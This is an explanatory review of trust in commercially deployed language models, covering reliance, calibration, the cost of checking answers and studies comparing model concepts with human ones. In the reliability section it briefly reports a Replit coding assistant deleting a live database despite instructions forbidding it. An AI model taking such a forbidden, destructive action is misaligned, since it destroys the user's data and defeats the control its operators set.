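# Trust in commercially deployed AI models: human-like representations, calibration and reliability

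## What does it mean to rely on an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models and sell access to them. Other firms use them to answer customers, review contracts, summarise medical notes and advise people about money. A wrong answer can lose someone money, harm their health or deprive them of a legal right. The person relying on the answer usually cannot see how the model arrived at it, and a wrong answer often reads just as well as a right one.

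### How a model produces an answer

A model can only process numbers, so software first cuts the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding. These numbers are like coordinates, in that tokens people use in similar ways end up near each other. The model then runs the lists through many layers of arithmetic, each of which adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens around it, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers ends up with different numbers from "bank" in a sentence about loans. Researchers call the resulting pattern of numbers the model's representation of the word or idea. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

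During training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make that token more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good replies, which is why a chatbot answers a question instead of continuing it.

A model normally chooses each token partly by chance. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) gives the example of "The sun rises in the …", which a model may usually complete with "east" but sometimes with "west", "morning" or "bread". A current model will hardly ever produce "bread", but it may well give two different answers to the same question. No step in the calculation compares the finished sentence with the world, so a probable sentence can be false. When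 a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

Most people use AI models through products. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the company that puts it to use with customers, staff or the public. The deployer writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to company documents and databases, rules out some subjects, and decides when a conversation should go to a human. (A model that uses such tools to carry out a task over several steps is an agent.) Other companies may be involved between the developer and the deployer. For example, Anthropic (2026) has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will build products on Anthropic's Claude models for clients in financial services, healthcare and the public sector. If a bank's customer gets a wrong answer from such a product, the fault may lie in the model, an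 outdated document at the bank or a careless instruction, and the customer cannot tell which.

When asked about their worries, users mention errors most often. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), Anthropic used a version of Claude to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries over one week in December 2025. Claude-based classifiers then sorted the answers. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. The category includes hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the work of checking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding as a sign that the concern is widespread.

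The figure needs some care because respondents could raise several worries (the average was 2.3), and unreliability was not the main one for many of those who raised it. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of a person's overall view of AI. Still, complaints about unreliability come largely from experience. Across all the interviews, 37% of respondents said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had seen it happen. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into it firsthand, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions.

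All of these people had found Claude useful enough to keep using. The general public ranks its fears differently. In a YouGov poll of 51,993 Americans, conducted for Anthropic in late 2025, respondents were asked about a list of 20 possible harms. The most common fears were job loss (64%), cognitive dependency (56%) and misinformation (52%). Users seem more concerned about unreliability than the public does, though the difference between open interviews and a fixed list could explain part of the gap.

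### Trust, reliance and reliability

Suppose a customer needs the money in her fixed-term savings account and asks the assistant in her bank's app whether she can close the account today without a charge. The assistant answers yes. If she closes the account and the answer is wrong, she will lose $200 of interest. She could call the bank first, which would take 15 minutes that she values at $5.

Her trust is her willingness to risk the $200. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) makes risk a condition of trust. If she had already read the account's terms or had nothing to lose, the question of trust would not arise. Her reliance is the act of closing the account because of the assistant's answer.

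Trust and reliance often go together, but a person can rely on an assistant she does not trust, for example if her rent is due tonight and the phone lines have closed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, therefore warn against using measurements of trust to judge whether people rely on a system at the right moments. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a similar gap. It found that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but Americans are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them.

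An assistant's reliability is how dependably it does what people ask of it. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four components, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. Consistency means that the customer would get the same answer if she asked again. Robustness means that she would still get that answer if she wrote "shut" instead of "close". Predictability means that she or the bank can tell when an answer is likely to be wrong. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that a failure does limited damage, such as losing her a month's interest rather than emptying her account. An average accuracy score does not measure any of these. Among their examples is a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. This is a much worse failure than a badly formatted answer, but a benchmark may count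 each as one failed task.

A customer relies appropriately on an AI model if she acts on its answer when it is right and rejects or checks it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will do well without relying on it appropriately, since she would have accepted a wrong answer just as readily.

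The source of the customer's trust also matters. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's actual capability causes it, and they propose testing this by making the system worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. If the customer trusts the assistant because the app looks good, a worse model behind the same screen wouldn't reduce her trust, so her trust is unwarranted even if the assistant is good.

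### When to check

The savings account also shows how good an answer has to be before acting on it makes sense. Suppose that the answer is right with probability p, that acting on a wrong answer costs L, and that a check which catches every error costs v. If the customer acts without checking, she loses L in a share 1 − p of cases and nothing in the rest, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If she checks, she pays v every time and loses nothing more. Acting unchecked is cheaper only when

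(1 − p) × L < v, which is the same as p > 1 − v/L.

Here v is $5 and L is $200, so the answer needs a better than 97.5% chance (1 − 5/200) of being right before she should skip the call. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, skipping the call saves her $5 but carries an expected loss of $10. The required chance rises with the possible loss, from 75% if she could lose $20 to 99.975% if she could lose $20,000. When the loss is a missed diagnosis, nobody can put a confident figure on L, but a larger loss still requires a higher chance of being right.

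Following the rule does not guarantee appropriate reliance in every case. If p is 99%, she is right to act without checking, but about one time in a hundred she will accept a wrong answer. If p is low, she has to check again and again, incurring v each time. One American respondent in Anthropic's interviews used the term "fact-check tax" for the burden of using an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong.

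Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derive a more general rule in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, where a person who doesn't accept the machine's answer has to work it out and might get it wrong. Their threshold for accepting the machine's answer is a − λ/(1 + β), where a is the person's own chance of being right, λ is the penalty for the effort, and 1 + β is the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one. Setting a to 1, λ to v and 1 + β to L gives the simple rule. If the bank's telephone staff are right only 98% of the time, the customer's threshold drops from 97.5% to 95.5%, because the call is worth less to her.

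Both versions assume that she has a believable value of p for the answer in front of her, and an assistant's average accuracy does not always give her one. Two assistants that are each right on 95% of questions can differ in how much they save her. If every answer from the first has the same 95% chance of being right, she has to call about all of them at $5 each, and the assistant saves her nothing. If nine in ten of the second assistant's answers are 99.9% certain, the rest are close to coin tosses, and she can tell which are which, she can act on the near-certain answers and call only about the others. Her average cost per question then falls to about 68 cents. Whether she can use a model's stated confidence to sort answers this way depends partly on its calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

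Bansal and colleagues tried to build this advantage into training. They trained simple classifiers for credit, reoffending and hospital mortality to maximise the expected payoff of person and machine together, rather than accuracy. Expected payoffs mostly rose while accuracy fell. But when they scored the actual right and wrong decisions, payoffs fell on every real dataset. Their training method did not deliver the practical gain, though the argument that the most accurate model need not be the best one to rely on still stands.

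The person who decides whether to check an AI model's answer is often not the one who bears the loss if it's wrong. Suppose a bank clerk uses an AI assistant to answer customers, and a mistake costs the bank $200 but costs the clerk only the equivalent of $40 in trouble. If a check costs $5, it is worthwhile for the clerk only when the assistant is right less than 87.5% of the time, but for the bank whenever it is right less than 97.5% of the time. An assistant that is right 95% of the time therefore gives the clerk reason to skip a check the bank would want. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyzes this conflict when employees choose how much effort to put into checking and miss some errors. A check that catches only half the errors is worth half as much, so people who are bad at spotting mistakes have less reason to look. In the paper's mathematical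 model, a tiny difference in that skill can make a worker stop checking altogether, and the employer can end up worse off than before it had the AI, even though everyone behaves rationally.

### Compatibility or track record

The rule requires a value for p, which in practice nobody gives the customer. She, or the bank on her behalf, needs some reason to expect the next answer to be right.

In *Stop debating whether AI is ‘sentient’* (The Next Web, June 2022), Ben Dickson of TechTalks based the reason to rely on a model on its similarity to humans. He wrote during a dispute over LaMDA, a conversational language model at Google, after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that it was sentient. Dickson thought people could argue about sentience forever because they mean different things by the word. For him, the practical question was how compatible such models are with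 the human mind and how far anyone can trust them with critical work. Human-compatibility here means the degree to which a model's concepts, common sense and errors match those of people.

Dickson's argument starts from what people leave out when they speak. Two brothers who say "mom" to each other have different memories of her, but they understand each other because they share so much experience. Children know about gravity, pain and family before they say their first word, and speakers rarely spell these things out because everyone knows them. A language model like LaMDA learns only from text, and no amount of text is sure to contain what people omit. Dickson therefore thinks its common sense rests on an unstable foundation.

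He then asked why people trust one another with responsible jobs, and answered that they assume others have senses, common sense and goals compatible with their own. Someone might train a chimpanzee to drive, but nobody would let it drive near pedestrians, and a parrot that had mastered many phrases would still make a poor customer service agent. He accepted the use of language models in search engines and light entertainment, but doubted that anyone could trust them as open-ended customer service agents or banking advisers, even after further training on relevant conversations. Companies have since used models in both roles, so his doubt can now be tested.

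A model's differences from the human mind don't by themselves make it dangerous to rely on. People trust pocket calculators with their taxes, though a calculator has nothing in common with a human mind. Dickson grants something like this when he notes that computers mastered chess, Go and protein folding without human cognitive abilities. He worries about open-ended work, where nobody can list in advance what the machine has to know. Compatibility with human thinking doesn't guarantee correct answers either, since human bank staff also make mistakes. It might help people predict where the errors will fall, as most customers can guess what a tired clerk is likely to get wrong. But Dickson's own remedy relies more on track record than on compatibility. He asked for benchmarks of consistency and common sense specific to each application, along with fixed limits at which a human operator takes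 over.

On the rival view, whether to rely on a model depends on its track record, whatever goes on inside it. Doctors prescribe lithium although neither they nor researchers can explain why it works. London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes the opposing demand that a system, or the expert who relies on it, should be able to justify a recommendation from causal knowledge of the field. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, develop a philosophical version of the rival view for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning, arguing that a person has good grounds for believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and does not need to see the mechanism.

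Even Durán thinks that reliability takes more than a good score. It also takes sound methods, expert knowledge of the subject and the scrutiny of a research community. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", with about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it on random labels, accuracy dropped to 48%, so the network had evidently picked up some real regularity in the photographs. Still, nobody has grounds for believing that a man is a criminal because of his face.

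Jacovi and Miller accommodate both views by distinguishing two reasons for trusting a doctor. A patient may trust the doctor because she cites respectable studies, so her reasoning matches the patient's idea of good medical reasoning. Jacovi and Miller call this intrinsic trust, and Dickson's demand is close to it. Or the patient may trust her because she has a long history of correct diagnoses, which they call extrinsic trust. For a machine, extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, so the test questions have to resemble the ones users will ask.

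To be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below the 2.5% in the savings example, the bank would need about 120 correct answers in a row to questions like the customer's. For the $20,000 loss, it would need about 12,000. If the bank then switches to a new version of the model, those answers are no longer enough to show that the error rate is low enough.

The two views therefore differ on questions that no test has covered. If a model has a long record on exactly the kind of question being asked, its likeness to a human mind adds little to that record. Without one, people need another reason to expect the model to keep performing as it has before. The reason Dickson found missing in LaMDA was that it didn't share people's concepts and common sense. Researchers can measure whether today's models share more of these, and whether that makes their mistakes rarer or easier to predict.

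## How similar are a model's internal representations to human concepts?

Researchers compare a model's representations with people's by looking at how each set of representations relate to one another. They call the measured match between a model's relations and people's representational alignment. They can't compare the representations directly, number by number, because a person's representation of "dog" is a pattern of activity in a brain. Even two models' representations rarely match directly. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that training the same program twice on the same data produces two different lists of numbers for "cat", because training starts from random values. In both models, though, "cat" ends up near "kitten" and far from "truck".

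### Two ways to measure similarity

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three objects, such as a lizard, a leaf and a dog, and picks the one least like the other two. Picking the leaf means treating the lizard and the dog as the most similar pair. Researchers can ask a model the same question in words, or they can work out its choice from its internal representations, which are lists of numbers. To do this, they calculate how similar each pair of representations is, find the most similar pair, and count the remaining object as the odd one out. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

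Suppose a person and a model have these similarities (the figures are invented):

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lizard and leaf | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dog and leaf | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The person sees the lizard and the dog as the most similar pair, so the leaf is the odd one out. For the model, the lizard and the leaf are the closest pair, perhaps because both are green, so the dog is the odd one out. The two choices differ, so this triplet counts as incorrect for the model. The model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human one, and random guessing would give 33.3%.

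People can't report such similarities directly, so researchers estimate them from choices. If people keep the lizard and the dog together in 60% of the triplets that contain both, the pair's similarity is 0.6.

No model can match every human choice, because people disagree. Most people will pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious answer. For one large set of photographs, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and calculated that the highest possible accuracy was 67.22%. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing (33%) and the best possible result. People also disagree about words. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and they agreed about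 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Representational similarity analysis uses the whole table of similarities instead of only the closest pair. Researchers fill in one table for people and one for the model, covering the same items, and calculate the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means that the similarities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The two columns above have a correlation of 0.5, which is above 0 because the dog and the leaf are the least similar pair in both. Adding 0.2 to each of the model's similarities would not change the correlation, because it depends only on the pattern. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items, and 240 items give 28,680 pairs.

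### Scale did not settle it for image models

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, applied these measures to image-recognition models. Their main human data were 1.46 million odd-one-out choices that 5,301 people made among photographs from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. Models that classified photographs more accurately were barely more likely to match people's choices (the correlation was 0.099), which suggests that better image recognition does not require more human-like concepts.

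Making a model larger often improved its accuracy but didn't consistently bring it closer to human judgments. The training goal mattered more. Networks with the same design but different training goals differed substantially in how well they matched people, while networks with different designs but the same goal matched people about equally well. Models trained on larger and more varied datasets, or on images paired with text, also matched people better. Food and animals were easy to recover from the models' representations, but sports-related and royal objects were not.

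Muttenthaler and colleagues also used some of the human choices to learn a simple linear transformation, which stretches and rotates a model's representations. The transformation substantially improved the match with human judgments on photographs that had not been used to learn it, and on two other sets of human judgments. This suggests that the models already represented much of what people use to compare objects, but in different proportions, so the raw scores understated the similarity.

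### The dimensions behind a model's choices

Language models can answer the odd-one-out question themselves. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected about 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, matching the size of a human dataset. Each set covers only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects, so the researchers needed a way to predict the rest.

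Their method gives each object a score on a set of dimensions. No score is negative and most are close to zero. To get the similarity of two objects, the program multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the products. It then adjusts the scores until the similarities predict the choices as well as possible. Nobody sets the meaning of the dimensions in advance, but people can usually name them afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest. An almond scores mainly on a food dimension, and a satellite on electronics and flying.

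Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier researchers had found 66 in the human data, so the totals match by design. Thirty-one of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. All three sets included dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. People also had dimensions for red, white and black and for shapes such as tubes, which the models mostly lacked. The models split some groups more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock and headwear.

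The comparison was not quite even, because people saw photographs while ChatGPT-3.5 received written definitions, and a definition of a fire engine may not mention that it is red. But Gemini received the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

Other studies find a similar gap. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people on about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text resembled people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory and motor features. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations from Meta's LLaMA3-70B fell short of the human ceiling on the THINGS photographs and diverged from people on visual dimensions.

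These findings partly support Dickson's argument that text leaves out what people learn through their bodies, but much of the structure of human concepts evidently does get into text. Adding images does not by itself eliminate the difference between models and people. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and 18 people compared pictures of objects that had the same shape but different materials. The model and the people agreed on 47% of 1,193 triplets, against 33% by chance, though people may also often disagree with each other about objects this similar.

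### Shared categories, weak typicality

People sort things into categories and judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. They rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a dress as a better example of clothing than a Band-Aid. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) takes such ratings from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compares them with the representations in more than 40 language models.

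To test the boundaries, the researchers had a clustering program sort the items into groups using only the model's internal numbers. They compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Models reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an early language model with 340 million internal settings, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

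The typicality test correlated the human ratings with how close each item was to its category's name in the model's representations, for example "robin" to "bird". For most models the correlation was below 0.2, and for BERT it was 0.38. The models' groups roughly matched human categories, but their representations only weakly reflected which members people consider central.

Shani and colleagues suggest that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. The models' groups scored better than human categories on a measure that combines how finely the groups divide the items with how widely the items spread within each group. But the clustering program works by minimising that spread, which gave its groups an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference, but they concern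 distances between lists of numbers, and a model with a poor correlation might still answer sensibly when asked which bird is more typical. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they had no access to those models' internal numbers.

### Are newer models closer to people?

Researchers can study a model's representations without access to its internals by asking it to make choices. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked each of 77 openly available models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used each model's choices to map 128 objects, then rotated, shifted and scaled the map to fit the human map as closely as possible. Their alignment score is the share of the variation in the human map that the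 fitted map explains.

Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and alignment, but size explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for other differences between the models. Instruction tuning, which is further training on good replies, was the best predictor of alignment. It may make a model's concepts more human-like, or models without it may be worse at answering the question, whatever their concepts are like. Studdiford and colleagues accept that their task draws on instruction-following as well as knowledge, and call their evidence correlational.

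Later versions of the study add OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which matched people less closely than several open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, a far smaller system that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, did notably well. Among the open models, those with higher scores on a broad reasoning benchmark usually matched people more closely (the correlation was 0.74). But GPT-5.4's result suggests that a company choosing between models can't assume a high test score means human-like concepts.

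Single words for objects are also an easy case. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental each sentence was. The sentences included idioms, sarcasm, jokes and slang such as "This food is gas". Half were altered versions that lost the relevant quality, such as "eat the bullet" instead of "bite the bullet". Each student rated about 32 sentences, and each model rated all of them.

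The study compared human and model ratings in two ways. It first averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the human averages with the model's. It then used representational similarity analysis, which calculates how far apart each pair of sentences is across all 40 questions and correlates the human distances with the model's. With the simpler of two prompts, GPT-4's correlations with people ranged from about 0.60 to 0.90 for the average ratings and from about 0.50 to 0.85 for the distances. Llama-3.2, a much smaller model, had a distance correlation of almost zero for sarcasm. A model can thus give human-like ratings on average and still differ from people in which sentences it rates similarly.

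The size of this gap is hard to determine. Averaging smooths out disagreements about single sentences, so the average ratings would probably agree better anyway. The human baseline, which is the correlation between the structures of two groups of students, also varied. It was between 0.95 and 1.00 in one study but between 0.75 and 0.85 in another, which overlaps with GPT-4's range. The "representations" here are patterns in the models' ratings, since nobody looked inside the models. The study also adds to the evidence on scale, because three successive Gemma models from Google, with 9, 27 and 31 billion internal settings, differed little in how closely their structure matched people's.

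### What a model can put into words

A model's answers may give a different picture of its concepts than its internal numbers do, so it helps to know how much of a representation appears in the answers. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each token in the model's vocabulary, they found the change in the internal numbers that most directly raises the chance of the model producing that token now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. Each change is a direction tied to a word.

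They then asked the model to tell them about a concept and recorded its internal numbers just before it replied. They subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to leave the part specific to this one. They split that part into two components, one built from at most 16 word directions and the other containing the remainder. The word-linked component typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the numbers.

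To test what this small component does, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer". When they replaced the model's internal soccer direction with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". They then repeated the test in 14 categories, swapping each concept's two components separately. Swapping the word-linked component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when they stopped the remainder from feeding back into the word-linked component.

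The model still uses the remainder, including for distinctions it is not ready to name. When a passage called for a past-tense verb, the model continued it correctly even though the word "past" did not appear in the word-linked component. The word appeared there only when the researchers asked when the events took place.

The 6–7% figure could be too low, since the method only finds concepts that the vocabulary covers with a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool. A small share of the variation can also carry much of the meaning. But if the finding holds for other models, a person who asks a model how it understands a term learns about only part of its representation, and that part may not be typical of the rest.

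### How the result depends on the test

Du and colleagues directly measured how much the method matters. For 48 objects, they built one table of similarities from a model's choices and another from the cosine similarities of its internal representations. The correlation between the two tables was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which handles images and text. Qwen2-VL's similarities matched people's more closely when they were based on its choices (a correlation of 0.70) than when they were based on its internal representations (0.42). Part of the reason may be that the representations came from the component that processes images, while the choices came from the whole model.

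How human-like a model looks also depends on which layer researchers test. In Shani and colleagues' tests, the layers that best separated birds from furniture were worse at placing robins closer than penguins to "bird". Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the layer that best matched people depended on the network's training. A researcher who reports only the best layer will make a model look more human-like than one who picks a layer in advance. The formula for comparing two sets of similarities seems to matter less, at least in Studdiford and colleagues' tests, where three formulas gave much the same results.

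People judge similarity differently depending on context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together as foods when the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, milk and wine may go together instead, as drinks. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) studied a stronger effect, in which people compare three pictures while a fourth provides context. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model with fixed similarities grouped the two vehicles and left out the dog. People who also saw a deer grouped the two pictures with animals and left out the canoe. Letting the context picture adjust the models' similarities raised their odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%. It helped even with models already tuned to human judgments using a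 method called AligNet. A low score may therefore mean that a model has the relevant concepts but weighs them wrongly for the situation.

A high similarity score also needs careful interpretation. Ramidi and Scharp note that models learn from data that people produced, so a shared structure may reflect how people describe the world rather than how the world is. Judging similarity is also only one part of using a concept. A bank's assistant could place "overdraft" between "loan" and "current account", as the staff would, and still quote a customer the wrong fee.

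## Do human-like representations make a model more dependable?

A bank's assistant could group financial terms the way the staff do and still quote the wrong fee. Human-like concepts therefore help the bank only if they make such mistakes rarer or easier to foresee. Several researchers expect them to do both. Most experiments testing this use image-recognition models, and only a few recent ones use language models.

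### The case for shared concepts

Dickson ties trust to likeness, and so does *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay that Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation. The essay bases trust on predictability. It argues that people can predict one another because they share the same human experience, and that AI systems, which don't share it, lack something that trust requires.

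Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that using a word correctly is weak evidence of having the same concept. When two people talk about an apple, one may picture a sweet red one and the other a tart green one, but both have held and bitten apples, so each can safely assume that the other knows what the word means. Nobody can assume this of ChatGPT. The paper draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. One of the paper's AI examples is an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background. Such a classifier seems competent when the wolves it is shown are in snow, but fails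 when a wolf is on grass.

They expect shared concepts to lead to fewer "weird" mistakes, meaning ones that a person wouldn't make. Unhuman behaviour can be catastrophic in a self-driving car, but they welcome it in a search for new ideas. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players with a move that he said no human would have made.

They also argue that a system must share people's concepts before it can share their values. Young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child may therefore disagree about what a fair share of juice is, even though both want to be fair. They think training a model on human ratings doesn't solve this problem, because the ratings reward behaviour and nobody knows how changing a model's behaviour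 affects its concepts.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, gives this argument a mathematical form. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows every route will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

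Suppose instead that the observer starts with even odds on her preference and thinks there is a 60% chance that she doesn't know about the building (these figures are invented). If she prefers fast food, she will certainly go there. If she prefers the bakery, she will end up at the fast-food restaurant 60% of the time. Once the observer has seen her there, the chance that she prefers the bakery is

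(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%.

The observer who ignores what Alice knows would put it at zero. In simulated mazes built on this pattern, a standard program for inferring goals from behaviour confidently picked the wrong goal, while a program that also inferred how the walker understood the maze picked the right one. The 100 people who were given the same task also took the walker's understanding into account.

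This supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The successful observer knows that the building is open, but Alice doesn't, so they understand the city differently. The observer gets her preference right by allowing for that difference. A bank's assistant likewise has to know what customers mean by "available balance", but it could represent that knowledge quite differently than they do.

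### Why the models in the middle might do worst

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted a U-shaped relationship between a model's likeness to people and how well it learns from a few examples. On their theory, the models most and least like people both learn well, and those in between do worst. If likeness to people made models more dependable, performance might be expected to improve steadily as likeness increases.

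They treat learning as a conversation. Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. She tells him whether it is more like a dog than a car, more like a car than a tree, and so on, until he can place it among the objects he already knows. If Bob judges similarity exactly as Alice does, he can use every answer as it stands. If he doesn't, some of her answers will be the wrong way round for him. Call the share of these flipped answers ε. The amount of information that Bob gets from each answer is then

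C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and the number of answers he needs is proportional to 1/C.

With no flipped answers, C is 1. If 10% are flipped, Bob needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and if 30% are flipped, he needs about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, no number is enough, because Alice's answers are no more informative than coin tosses. Above 50%, he needs fewer again. If he knows that 90% are flipped, he can reverse all of them and be right 90% of the time, so he again needs about 1.9 times as many. In machine learning, Alice is the person who labels the training examples, Bob is the model, and each answer is a labelled example.

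Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image-recognition models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned 100 new categories from 1 to 80 examples of each. They also measured the models' accuracy on three collections of difficult images. One of these, ImageNet-A, consists of unaltered photographs that people recognise more easily than models do. The table gives average accuracy for groups of five models, chosen by how closely they matched people.

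| Images | Most human-like five | Five nearest the average | Least human-like five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These figures use the measure of likeness that produced the widest gaps between groups, but the groups came in the same order on the other two. The most human-like models also learned best from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths concluded that human alignment is often sufficient for these abilities but not necessary, since the least human-like models did fairly well too. They suggested that a developer who can't achieve high alignment may do better to avoid it, because a partial increase could move a model into the middle range, where models did worse.

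This evidence does not strongly support the word "sufficient", because the groups of five are small and the most human-like models may simply be better models. After correcting for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the researchers found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.24 between accuracy on the difficult images and how far a model's likeness to people was from average. The good results among the least human-like models may also be partly due to design, since all the models in one family, BEiT, were very unlike people and learned well from few examples.

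The test also doesn't quite match the theory. In the theory, the worst point is 50% flipped answers, the rate expected from a model whose answers are unrelated to human judgment. To reach the good left-hand end of the curve, a model would have to reverse human judgments systematically. The test put the bottom of the curve at the average model instead. Finding a curve of roughly the right shape therefore doesn't confirm the explanation.

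Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found that a model's likeness to people, measured on photographs of natural objects, predicted less about how well it learned to recognise clothing, and less still about handwritten digits. This result may matter more to a company buying a model, because one that groups animals and furniture as people do could still be unremarkable at reading contracts. They add that in fields such as protein folding and drug design, human concepts may not help at all, and a model should match the physical laws instead.

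### Making a model more human-like

Researchers have to change a model to learn whether making it more human-like would improve it, because comparing existing models can't show this. The first attempts showed that such changes can make a model worse. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) adjusted the representations of image models to match people's odd-one-out choices as closely as possible. The models then did worse at learning from few examples and at spotting images that didn't belong.

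The human choices came from random sets of three objects, so they mostly reflected broad differences, such as that between animals and vehicles. Fitting the models closely to these choices disrupted the finer distinctions they had learned. In one model, only 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbour. When the researchers added a penalty for disturbing these local relations, the share rose to 76.3%, and the adjusted models improved on both kinds of task. Yet the version that damaged performance matched human judgments slightly better than the version that improved it. A higher likeness score is therefore a poor target in itself, and the benefit depends on which human distinctions a model gains and what it loses.

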